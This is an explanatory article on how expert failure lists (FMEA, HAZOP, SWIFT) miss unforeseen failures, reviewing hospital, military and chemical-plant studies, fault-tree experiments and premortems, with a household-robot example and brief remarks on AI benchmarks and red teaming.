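# Unknown unknowns in safety testing: what expert lists of failure modes miss, and what can guard against the rest

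## What are unknown unknowns, and how do experts list what could go wrong?

An unknown unknown is something a person does not know and is not aware of not knowing. In safety work, it means a failure that nobody responsible for a system had thought of before it occurred. Such failures matter for testing because safety tests usually begin with a list. Experts write down the ways a chemical plant or an AI system could go wrong, and testers check the system against that list. If a failure is missing from the list, testers learn little about it from the results.

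American defence contractors were talking about unknown unknowns in the 1960s, and shortened the phrase to "unk-unks". The full phrase reached the general public on 12 February 2002, at a Pentagon briefing with Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense. A reporter cited reports that there was no evidence of a direct link between Iraq and terrorists, and asked whether any evidence showed that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply them with weapons of mass destruction. In CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replies that reports that something hasn't happened always interest him, because besides the things people know they don't know, there are "the ones we don't know we don't know". Another reporter objected that the question was about what evidence Rumsfeld had, which he could know.

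In *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld traced the remark to William Graham, a former head of NASA who served with him on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Members of that commission worried about intelligence briefers who had no information about some foreign activity and concluded that it was not taking place. A passed safety test invites the same inference, because it is also a report that something has not happened.

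### The four boxes

Rumsfeld named three combinations of knowledge and awareness. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek later added the fourth, the unknown known, meaning beliefs that people hold but refuse to acknowledge. In safety work, a milder definition is more useful, where an unknown known is knowledge that a person or organisation has but fails to use. A drive to work can illustrate all four combinations.

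| | The driver is aware of it | The driver is not aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Known known: the trip takes 25 minutes on an empty road. | Unknown known: the driver read last week that the bridge would close today, and remembers only at the barrier. |
| **Unknown** | Known unknown: how heavy the traffic will be this morning. | Unknown unknown: a marten has chewed through the ignition cable overnight, and the driver has never heard of martens doing this. |

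The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in 1921 between risk, where people can measure the chances, as with a die, and uncertainty, where they cannot. An unknown unknown is an extreme case of uncertainty, because even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

A driver in Germany, where insurers sell cover against marten damage, would put the chewed cable in a different category. "Unknown" always means unknown to some person or team, and what a team knows can depend on luck. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a handbook for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, has two worked examples in which a team considers whether anyone checks incoming cylinders. In the hydrogen fluoride example, nobody has considered a check because the supplier has never caused problems. In the chlorine example, someone does check the cylinders because the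 supplier once sent one containing phosgene, another poison gas.

A failure that gets past the tests is unforeseen if nobody responsible had thought of it. It is known but untested if people had thought of it but no test in use checked for it. The two can look the same from the outside, since the system passed its tests and then failed, but they need different remedies. A known but untested failure needs a test, and the obstacle to writing one is usually money or priorities. Nobody can write a test for a failure that nobody has thought of, and running the existing tests more often will probably not help. The team must either learn to anticipate more failures or add protection that works without anyone having identified the failure in advance.

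### Three ways to make a list

Suppose an owner tells a household robot to carry a box across the living room. The engineers who assess the robot have never seen this house. The box holds the cellar door shut because the latch is broken, and a small child lives there. If the robot does as asked, the child can reach the cellar stairs. This is a side effect, a change that a system causes beyond what anyone asked for.

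Experts might start with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong. ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019) traces the method from a 1949 military manual through NASA's Apollo missions to Ford, which brought it into the car industry during the controversy over the safety of its Pinto. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, publishes a version for nursing homes and compares it to checking the traffic news before leaving for work.

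The team first divides the job into steps: find the box, grip and lift it, cross the room, put it down. Then it takes each step in turn and writes down how that step can fail. The gripper may slip. A wheel may catch on the rug, or the cameras may fail to pick out a person lying on the floor. Next to each failure mode the team notes causes and effects, and then it assigns scores. The usual formula, as set out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, is

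risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability

with each factor usually on a ten-point scale, so that the result lies between 1 and 1,000. A high score for detectability conventionally means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. A slipping gripper with severity 6, probability 4 and detectability 3 gets 72. A battery that runs flat halfway across the room might get 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, and the team would work on the gripper first. The worksheet in Public Health Wales' *Failure modes and effects analysis toolkit* also has a column for the person who must act on each item.

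The scores depend on which guide a team follows. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, analysts typically assume the worst case, with existing safeguards not working. CMS tells teams to choose the most likely outcome, because a team that rates every failure as catastrophic will have to act on all of them.

The rule for when to stop is more important for completeness, which means leaving out no failure that matters. In the CMS procedure, the team stops listing when it "is satisfied all possible failures have been identified", and there is no other check at this point. CMS does try to make the team harder to satisfy. It wants the team to include people from all shifts, because night staff may see problems that day staff never meet, and few managers, because staff may not speak freely in front of them.

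The cellar door would probably not be on this list, because every step of the job goes right. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that FMEAs rarely investigate harm that occurs when a system operates successfully.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended and looks for departures from it. Chemical engineers developed the method, and the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, describes the procedure in IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The team divides the system into parts and expresses the intent of each part as a set of properties. It then combines every property with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For the part of the job in which the robot crosses the room, some of the resulting grid might look like this:

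| Guide word | Load | Speed | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot sets off without the box. | The robot stops halfway and blocks the room. | The robot never puts the box down. |
| More | The box is heavier than expected. | The robot goes too fast to stop for a person. | |
| As well as | The robot drags the rug along with the box. | | The robot puts the box down on top of a toy. |
| Other than | The robot picks up the cat's carrier. | | The robot leaves the box against a hot radiator. |

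Some cells stay empty because the combination makes no sense. For the rest, the team discusses possible causes and consequences, looks at what protection already exists and decides whether anyone needs to act. The grid grows quickly. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) applied a version of the method to a robotic walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. That one task had nine conditions, which combined with six guide words to give 54 deviations. For example, one condition was that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to it describes a case where the robot is out of position and the patient may fall when trying to stand.

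The grid can find the cellar door only if somebody has listed the box's starting place as a property. The guide word "as well as" might then lead the team to ask what else changes when the box leaves. The IEC says that for a comprehensive result, the properties must cover all aspects of the design intent and the guide words must cover all possible deviations. It also concedes that the choice of properties is partly subjective. Even a full grid can miss hazards. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten oil and gas operators and pointed out that a team can consider the right deviation and still fail to recognise its causes or consequences.

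One modest strength of HAZOP is that a team can record what it doesn't know. In the U.S. Department of Energy's sample worksheet, the entry for an interrupted supply of hydrogen fluoride lists the consequences for the next process as unknown and assigns someone to find out. The meeting may have turned an unknown unknown into a known unknown.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is the loosest of these methods. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes it as a combination of checklists and brainstorming, which its developers intended as an efficient alternative to HAZOP. *Beyond FMEA* (Card, Ward and Clarkson, 2012) presented it to healthcare readers as an alternative to FMEA. A facilitator goes through the system at a fairly high level and asks questions that begin with "what if". The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing these questions from checklists, past incidents and standards.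 In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), facilitators worked through a diagram of the tasks at a London clinic for patients on blood thinners. At the step "obtain patient list", they asked what would happen if staff did not obtain it, then asked follow-up questions. The session took two hours, while an FMEA of the same service on the same day took six.

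For the robot, somebody might ask what happens if the lights are off, or if the owner calls it back halfway. Somebody might also ask whether the box was there for a reason. That question leads to the cellar door, and it needs no special property or guide word, but nothing in the procedure makes anyone ask it. The checklist is supposed to compensate for this, and sometimes it does. In the U.S. Department of Energy's hydrogen fluoride example, free questioning produces eight questions, and a checklist then adds two failures that could each kill someone, a relief valve that fails closed and an operator who disconnects a cylinder without shutting its valve. But the checklist is also a list that somebody wrote from experience.

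### From a list to a test

To turn an entry on the list into a test, engineers have to supply a scenario, a measure and a pass mark. For example, to test the entry "robot fails to stop for a person", a tester might push a child-sized dummy into the robot's path from a metre away and measure the gap that remains when the robot stops. The robot passes if the gap is at least 20 centimetres in 99 runs out of 100.

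If the cellar door never made the list, it gets none of these. The test room has no cellar, and even if it did, the tester would be measuring the gap in front of the dummy, so the door could swing open behind the robot without changing the score. A robot that checks what a box is holding shut would get the same result as one that doesn't.

Teams also drop some listed failures before testing. In the fifth step of the CMS procedure, the team chooses which failures to work on, because eliminating every one takes too long and is often unnecessary. In the U.S. Department of Energy's sample HAZOP, the team lists a pipe rupture that could kill people but notes that no action is needed, because the event is unlikely and the pipe is protected against impacts. That judgement may well be sensible, but such decisions are also how known but untested failures come about. After an accident, the old worksheets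 can show whether the team had thought of the failure.

AI developers rely heavily on two further kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. For the robot, it could be a hundred furnished rooms and a count of collisions; for a chatbot, several hundred requests for help with crimes and a count of refusals. The designers choose everything beforehand, so a benchmark is a particularly rigid kind of list. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, and they can change their approach as they go. They might roll a ball under the robot's wheels, or rephrase a request until the chatbot gives in. Because red teams can change the scenario, they do find things that nobody had written down, but it is harder for them to change what they measure. A red team told to make the robot hit someone will watch for collisions, and may not notice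 the door unless its members are also looking at the rest of the room.

How much do expert lists miss in cases where someone can check them? Can any method that doesn't depend on a list make up for what they miss? One proposal is to penalize the robot for every change it makes to the room, whether or not anyone has called that change harmful. But someone still has to decide what counts as a change, and moving the box is also a change, so the robot would be penalized for it.

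## How many failures do expert teams miss?

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a hospital ward or a chemical plant can fail, so researchers have to check a team's list against another incomplete one. Some use incident records, which include only failures that happened and were reported. Others give the same task to a second team and look at what each team found that the other didn't. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals.

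### Lists against recorded incidents

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber studied two teams from two large teaching hospitals in an English hospital trust. In 2009, each team carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that require blood-level monitoring. The researchers then searched the trust's records for incidents with these drugs reported between January 2006 and January 2009. They found 52, and 22 remained after they excluded cases such as those involving children or patients on dialysis.

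The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the 22. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, where a patient didn't get the drug when they should have. In the remaining two, somebody had prescribed the wrong route (the way the drug enters the body).

An omitted dose was the most commonly reported failure in the trust's own records. Those records already existed when the teams met, so the failure was an unknown known for the trust. Applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to the dose would have revealed it at once. The teams had also understood the process. A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists around the wards drew a separate chart of it, with the same main steps as theirs.

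Shebl and colleagues also asked for comments from 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, too few to estimate a rate. But one of them, a senior doctor, immediately named more gaps, including checks for allergies and a record of the patient's weight and age.

Even when the teams had listed a failure, they judged its frequency poorly. They expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. A hospital that used these scores to decide what to test first might well choose the wrong things.

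A cancer centre in north-west England made a similar check on its radiotherapy for lung cancer (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*). Gilmore drafted 34 failure modes, and at a two-hour meeting a team of two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers dropped two and added four, leaving 36. Over two years the centre treated 750 patients with the technique, and staff reported 38 incidents, none of which harmed anyone.

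The expert team's list had no entry for 13 of the failures. Six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two cases staff failed to take a weekly image, and in one, nobody told the patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a technical fault that produced a treatment plan the machine could not deliver. The manufacturer considered it rare and unpredictable.

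Only that fault looks like an unknown unknown in the strict sense, since everyone who works in a hospital knows about delays. According to Gilmore and Rowbottom, the team had talked mainly about things people do wrong, and much less about things they do late or not at all. The omitted doses fit the same pattern. The centre then added four failure modes to its list. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024), Kornek, Lotter and colleagues tested a way to make such checks routine by linking an incident reporting system directly to a German hospital's FMEA database.

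The apparent size of the gap depends on the denominator. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, compared an FMEA of another kind of radiotherapy with two and a half years of near misses. The team had listed 63 failure modes, and the hospital's log contained 33 near misses, 13 of which the team had not anticipated. Yang and colleagues added the 13 to the 63, for a total of 76 possible failures, and reported that the FMEA missed 17%. But the 13 were 39% of the 33 near misses that occurred.

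The larger figure better indicates how often events will surprise the team, because the smaller one also counts in the team's favor 43 failures that never appeared in the log. Those entries are still useful, since some may describe serious failures that haven't happened yet, and a hospital that relied only on its log would have no warning of them.

The two radiotherapy studies suggest that the failures the teams missed were generally less serious, but not all were minor. Gilmore and Rowbottom gave the missed failures an average severity below 3 out of 10, and Yang and colleagues found them significantly less severe than the listed ones. *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract on the same 33 near misses, reports that three of the 13 were rated severe or critical in the hospital's log.

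The incident records also have large gaps. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' records. In another, spontaneous reports covered 1% of prescribing errors. At the cancer centre, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports and doctors filed none.

This could bias the results in either direction. Staff can easily notice a missing entry on a drug chart, so they may report omitted doses more readily than other errors, in which case the antibiotic teams did better than 13 out of 22. But if the failures that nobody reports are also the ones that nobody thinks to list, the teams did worse. With only 22 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the teams' 59% would run from roughly 39% to 77% even if the sample were fair.

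### Two teams, one job

Comparing two teams doesn't depend on anyone reporting an incident. Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared the two antibiotic FMEAs with each other before they turned to the records. Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012) summarises that study for medical laboratories. At the London clinic for patients on blood thinners, Potts and colleagues had one team of five use SWIFT and another team of five use HFMEA, a version of FMEA that the US Veterans Administration designed for healthcare.

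In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome studied two contractors bidding to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with the same unnamed equipment for a mobile land platform. Both had to list hazards under the same safety standard, and they used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. An independent auditor compared their lists halfway through this phase of the project, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first result, compared them again at the end.

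| Comparison | First list | Second list | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospital FMEAs (Westgard) | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| SWIFT and HFMEA (Potts and colleagues) | 61 | 72 | 17 of the 61, which correspond to 16 of the 72 |
| Two contractors, halfway (Caseley and colleagues) | 45 | 33 | 22 |
| The same contractors, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 |

Only about a third of the entries appeared on both antibiotic teams' lists. The teams also disagreed about which five failures mattered most, and one team's risk priority numbers added up to almost four times the other's. Together the two lists held about 83 different failures, but neither included an omitted dose. Two teams can easily overlook the same failure, so comparing their lists shows only the minimum number they missed.

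At the clinic, the HFMEA team had a partial match for another 11 of SWIFT's 61 risks and no match for the remaining 33. Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap that about 190 risks may exist in total. The overlap varied a lot between tasks. For the blood test that measures clotting, the HFMEA team found four of SWIFT's five risks. For scheduling appointments, SWIFT produced five risks and HFMEA produced 13, with no full matches.

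Some of the unmatched items were serious. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT team fully matched none of these and had no match of any kind for seven, including recording an incorrect dose and losing track of patients who miss appointments.

The teams were small, and none of the ten participants had used such a method before. The HFMEA team had less than 30 hours of staff time and the SWIFT team only ten, while a typical published FMEA in healthcare takes about 96, according to figures Westgard quotes. The two teams differed in people, method and time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the low overlap. But the same experienced facilitators ran both sessions and gave both teams the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which should have made the lists more alike. Potts and colleagues point out that small clinics face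 these constraints in practice, and that healthcare organisations are encouraging this kind of staff to use the methods.

Nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, although nine wanted more time. Under the CMS rule that a team stops listing when it is satisfied, both teams could have stopped there.

Earlier interviews and analyses of past incidents at the clinic suggest that they were wrong. These indicated that the most serious risks arise when patients move between organisations, and that communication with family doctors was a particular problem. Both teams largely missed this because the diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the staff take blood samples. The HFMEA team discussed how well patients understand their treatment, but put the subject aside because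 it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

Some of these failures were excluded before the teams asked their first "what if" question. Whoever drew the diagram had already decided what counted as part of the clinic, so the teams could follow the procedure perfectly and still miss failures outside it. Potts and colleagues recommend that teams write down problems that seem out of scope and regularly reconsider whether the scope should change.

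The military contractors did much better. By the end, each had listed at least 85% of the hazards on the other's list. Their analysts were professional safety engineers, and the two firms had spent 344 and 350 hours on early safety tasks, including the first hazard lists. They could also revise their lists, and between the two comparisons one shrank by five hazards and the other grew by eight. Caseley and colleagues think these changes may reflect a maturing process.

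Experience and time probably help, though one pair of firms is weak evidence. Caseley and colleagues also review earlier experiments by Suokas, and in one of these the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Even the contractors left out some obvious hazards, with one omitting inadequate ventilation and the other omitting excessive vibration. Some of the other differences arose because the two firms had proposed different designs, so not every unmatched hazard was an oversight.

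Even when both contractors identified the same hazard, they sometimes disagreed about its severity. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". At least some of the disagreement had a sensible explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

### When are two entries the same failure?

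All these counts depend on somebody's judgement about which entries match. At the clinic, two researchers compared the lists independently, and their first attempt showed only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added a category for partial matches and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. An example of a partial match is that one team had written that staff might be unaware of a patient's transport needs, and the other that staff might be unaware of special requirements in general.

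The military auditors had the most trouble when one contractor's entry corresponded to several of the other's. For example, one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other wrote "human error". If an auditor accepts that as a match, "human error" will match almost anything a person could do wrong.

A short list of broad entries can therefore look more complete than a long list of precise ones. The entry "robot harms a child" would cover the open cellar door, so a researcher might count the accident as anticipated, even though no tester could have worked out from that entry that the box was holding the door shut. The military lists contained fairly broad hazards, such as excessive noise, which may partly explain why the lists overlapped so much.

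The radiotherapy list had the same problem. Gilmore and Rowbottom acknowledge that one entry, "planner produces an undeliverable plan", had many possible causes. Gilmore also drafted most of the list and then compared it with the incidents himself, so nobody independent judged whether the entries had anticipated them. There is no agreed level of detail for such work. Published FMEAs of radiosurgery, a more specialised treatment, contain from 86 to 409 failure modes, partly because some teams include equipment setup and others may not.

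### Does HAZOP do better in chemical plants?

Chemical engineers have used HAZOP for decades and have investigated many accidents, so they should have the best evidence on how many failures expert teams miss. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) refers to studies in which investigators checked after an incident whether the earlier analysis had predicted it. According to the paper, these investigators commonly find that teams had identified only half of the important scenarios.

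That figure probably makes HAZOP look worse than it is. When a team identifies a hazard and the plant installs a good safeguard, the accident may never happen, so there is nothing to investigate. Missed hazards are therefore overrepresented among accidents. The antibiotic study avoids this problem because its incidents happened before the lists were written, so the lists could not have prevented them.

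Suokas's experiments gave somewhat better results. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP teams found 89% of the known hazards of the kind HAZOP is designed to find and 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a HAZOP, because hazards the method doesn't cover can also cause accidents.

Researchers who favour the method accept that it has limits. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call HAZOP and FMEA successful in that they are recognised worldwide, but see continuing problems with the quality of human imagination, the breadth and depth of the outcomes that teams consider, and the different ways a plant operates. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, write that nobody can guarantee a team has reviewed every possibility, and that many accidents followed scenarios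 nobody had thought of in the early analysis. They recommend that plants keep learning from near misses and upsets after the HAZOP.

Some practitioners think this blames the method for the way people use it. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, argues that a well-run one will find most accident scenarios and nearly all of the major ones. It says this takes an expert leader and team, up-to-date drawings, and separate reviews of start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The consultants say that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen outside normal running, and that more than 80% of the HAZOPs they have audited don't cover these periods properly.

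The consultants' best evidence is a set of trials at several sites, where two equally expert teams analysed the same unit. The findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other had found. If that is right, expert HAZOP teams agree far more than the hospital teams did. But the consultants don't give the number of trials or the teams' lists, so nobody else can check how they matched the findings or what they counted as major. The 5% also leaves out any major scenario that both teams missed.

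Their broader claim is hard to test because it has so many conditions. If an accident was not in the HAZOP report, a defender of the method can usually find an outdated drawing or a missing expert to blame. The consultants themselves attribute gaps in a site's knowledge, in the cases they investigated, to poor management of safety information. They also have a commercial interest, since they lead HAZOPs for clients and recommend more thorough analysis.

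Still, their diagnosis is plausible and has some support from outside the firm. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009) draws on chemical accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, a government body, and argues that companies leave hazards undetected or unappreciated because they misapply the techniques. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has a list of common omissions, which includes overlooking where a relief device discharges. Any team could read that list before it starts, so the profession knows these failures well even when a particular team misses them.

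The consultants' defence is also a severe criticism of ordinary practice. Tew and Bridges, who work for the same firm, estimate in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2017) that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. Engineers already know that a plant has to start up, so much of the gap comes from a decision about what to analyse, as it did at the London clinic. A team that works harder within those limits won't close it.

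None of the lists in these studies was complete, and the better teams had fairly similar results. In the three hospital comparisons, teams had anticipated between 59% and 66% of the incidents that staff reported, so it makes sense to test for the failures experts list. Most of what the teams missed was ordinary, and they could have learned of it from a colleague or an old incident report. The studies can't count failures that no team listed and nobody has reported.

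## Why do experts overlook failures, and can they be helped to imagine more?

Staff at the London clinic were confident in lists that had missed a serious problem. In the 1970s, psychologists deliberately caused a similar mistake using a diagram of why a car won't start.

### The missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram with one failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when such a diagram leaves causes out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the task and gives the main figures.

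The researchers asked college students to consider trips delayed by at least a minute because the engine wouldn't start. For every 100 such delays, the students estimated how many came from each cause on the diagram. The full tree had six named causes and a seventh branch, "all other problems". The instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. Two more groups got the same warning but saw trees that were missing three of the six causes.

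If these students had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved the delays due to those causes into "all other problems". That branch should have grown from 7.8 delays in 100 to 46.8 in the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief, but it grew only to 14.0.

| Delays per 100 | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, three causes removed (29) | Students, the other three removed (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, three causes removed (16) |
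|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 | 10.8 | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 | 24.8 | removed |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 | 2.5 | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
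| All other problems, with full allowance for the missing causes | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

People assigned most of the missing delays to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43. In the researchers' words, "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind". They repeated the result in a second study, where people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole system look safer.

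The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which may be somewhat harsh. With the same three causes missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics, and they still moved less than half of what they should have.

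The experiment compared people's estimates with those of others who saw the full tree, not with garage records. It shows that estimates depend heavily on what the diagram includes, but not which estimates were right. Any mechanic also knows about the missing causes, so they were closer to unknown knowns than to unknown unknowns. People would probably not do better with causes they have never heard of.

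Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when the diagram split it into two branches. An FMEA team that writes ten entries about the robot's gripper and two about the rest of the house may therefore conclude that most of the danger is in the gripper.

### Why a list feels complete

The students may have trusted the diagram, reasonably assuming that a researcher's chart of causes would include the main ones and that "all other problems" was a small remainder. If so, the experiment would provide little evidence about experts who write their own lists.

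In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same underestimation among professional managers in the hospitality industry. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then set out to separate three explanations:

- **Credibility:** people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. The researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was.
- **Availability:** people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the label "all other problems" brings few to mind. The researchers had people generate causes as a separate task.
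- **Ambiguity:** people file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. If a marten chews the ignition cable and the tree has no ignition branch, somebody may count it as an engine problem. The researchers observed how people sorted causes into categories.

People had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation. Russo and Kolzow regard availability as a broad threat to such estimates, and found that any ambiguity a tree's designers can't eliminate makes the estimates worse.

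This matters for the rule that a team may stop when it is satisfied. A team feels satisfied when no further failures come to mind, but its members can't easily tell whether that is because few remain or because the remaining ones are hard to recall.

Recent experience can also limit what people prepare for. In a study of flood plains that Slovic and colleagues quote, the geographer Robert Kates found that people didn't seem to worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently lived through.

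Experts can be badly wrong about the limits of their own knowledge even when they know exactly what they are estimating. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

An obvious remedy, making people think of more causes before they judge how many are missing, can lower their estimate. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who had to generate more reasons gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to generate fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few were left.

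Further experiments in the same paper suggest that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the reasons they recalled and were less influenced by how hard the recall felt. They were also more accurate with a pruned tree, though they still didn't allow fully for what was missing. Listing causes at length may therefore help experienced engineers but mislead newcomers, and the clinic staff might be closer to the newcomers.

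### More people, same gap

Most methods for listing failures rely on group discussion. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, thought that people would produce far more ideas together than alone. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block tested this at Yale by comparing groups of four with sets of four people who worked separately. After the researchers pooled the separate lists and removed duplicates, the people who worked alone had nearly twice as many ideas as the groups.

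Later experiments repeatedly found a loss of this kind. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of it to waiting to speak. They put people in separate rooms and let each speak only when nobody else was speaking, and this alone cut the number of ideas sharply. While one person talks, the others can forget what they were going to say or decide that it isn't worth saying.

These studies mostly gave students simple questions. A HAZOP team has to work out how a deviation in one part of a plant affects another. Its members may each know too little to do that alone, so they need to discuss it. But they can write their own lists first, which also preserves differences that a conversation might remove. Pooling the two lists from the London clinic would have given more than a hundred risks, far more than either team found alone.

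Separate lists help less if everyone believes the same wrong thing. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators restarting a reactor after a catalyst change warmed it with ethylbenzene. Everyone involved, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst and that a runaway reaction was therefore impossible.

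Scientists had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. Other Shell plants had already had similar incidents, without an explosion, so the failure was an unknown known for the company. A second team at Moerdijk with the same training and documents would probably have ruled out the same reaction, but someone from one of the other plants might have stopped them.

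Shared training can also leave whole categories of failure unexamined. Slovic and colleagues collected several that technical experts tend to overlook. For example, one event can disable several safeguards that are supposed to be independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Experts also tend to overlook how people respond to protection. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people then built more on the flood plain, and average yearly losses rose.

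The people who know a design best may be poorly placed to criticise it. Elhosary (2024) lists this among the known limits of HAZOP, along with a poorly defined scope and a focus on single events rather than combinations. This is a reason to mix insiders with outsiders, but neither the brainstorming research nor the fault-tree experiments tested whether a mixed team misses fewer failures.

### Imagining that the failure has already happened

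Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, popularised a different way to get people thinking about failure. At the start of a project, the leader announces that it has already failed and asks the team what did go wrong, instead of what might. Each member writes down reasons alone before anyone speaks. The team then goes around the table, taking one reason at a time from each person until all are recorded.

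This avoids the waiting problem and may also make criticism easier. In one of Klein's examples, a premortem helped a team list a failure that somebody in the room already knew about. A member of a military software project who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but had been reluctant to mention it.

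The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In his article, Klein cites one experiment, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins, in *The premortem*, checked the experiment and found that people had produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined an event as certain. Mitchell and colleagues had not assessed whether the reasons were any good.

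Later studies looked at more than the number of reasons. *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) compared the premortem with brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed serious problems, so the researchers could check whether any team found them.

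Collins reports that the premortem teams found more of these missed problems and produced more risks that a panel of senior academics rated as both creative and plausible. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests. This comparison is the best evidence that a premortem can help people find failures that others overlooked, although the 101 participants would have formed only about twenty teams.

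The premortem has less of an advantage over other pessimistic questions. *Improving Planning*, a thesis with three experiments, compared it with asking people for the worst case. When 72 people assessed their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure. The premortem produced more in another experiment, where 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team with time for two sessions would probably gain more by using both questions than by repeating one.

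The thesis also reports a field test of the premortem, in which 52 army cadets completed six exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military review of the plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and took no longer.

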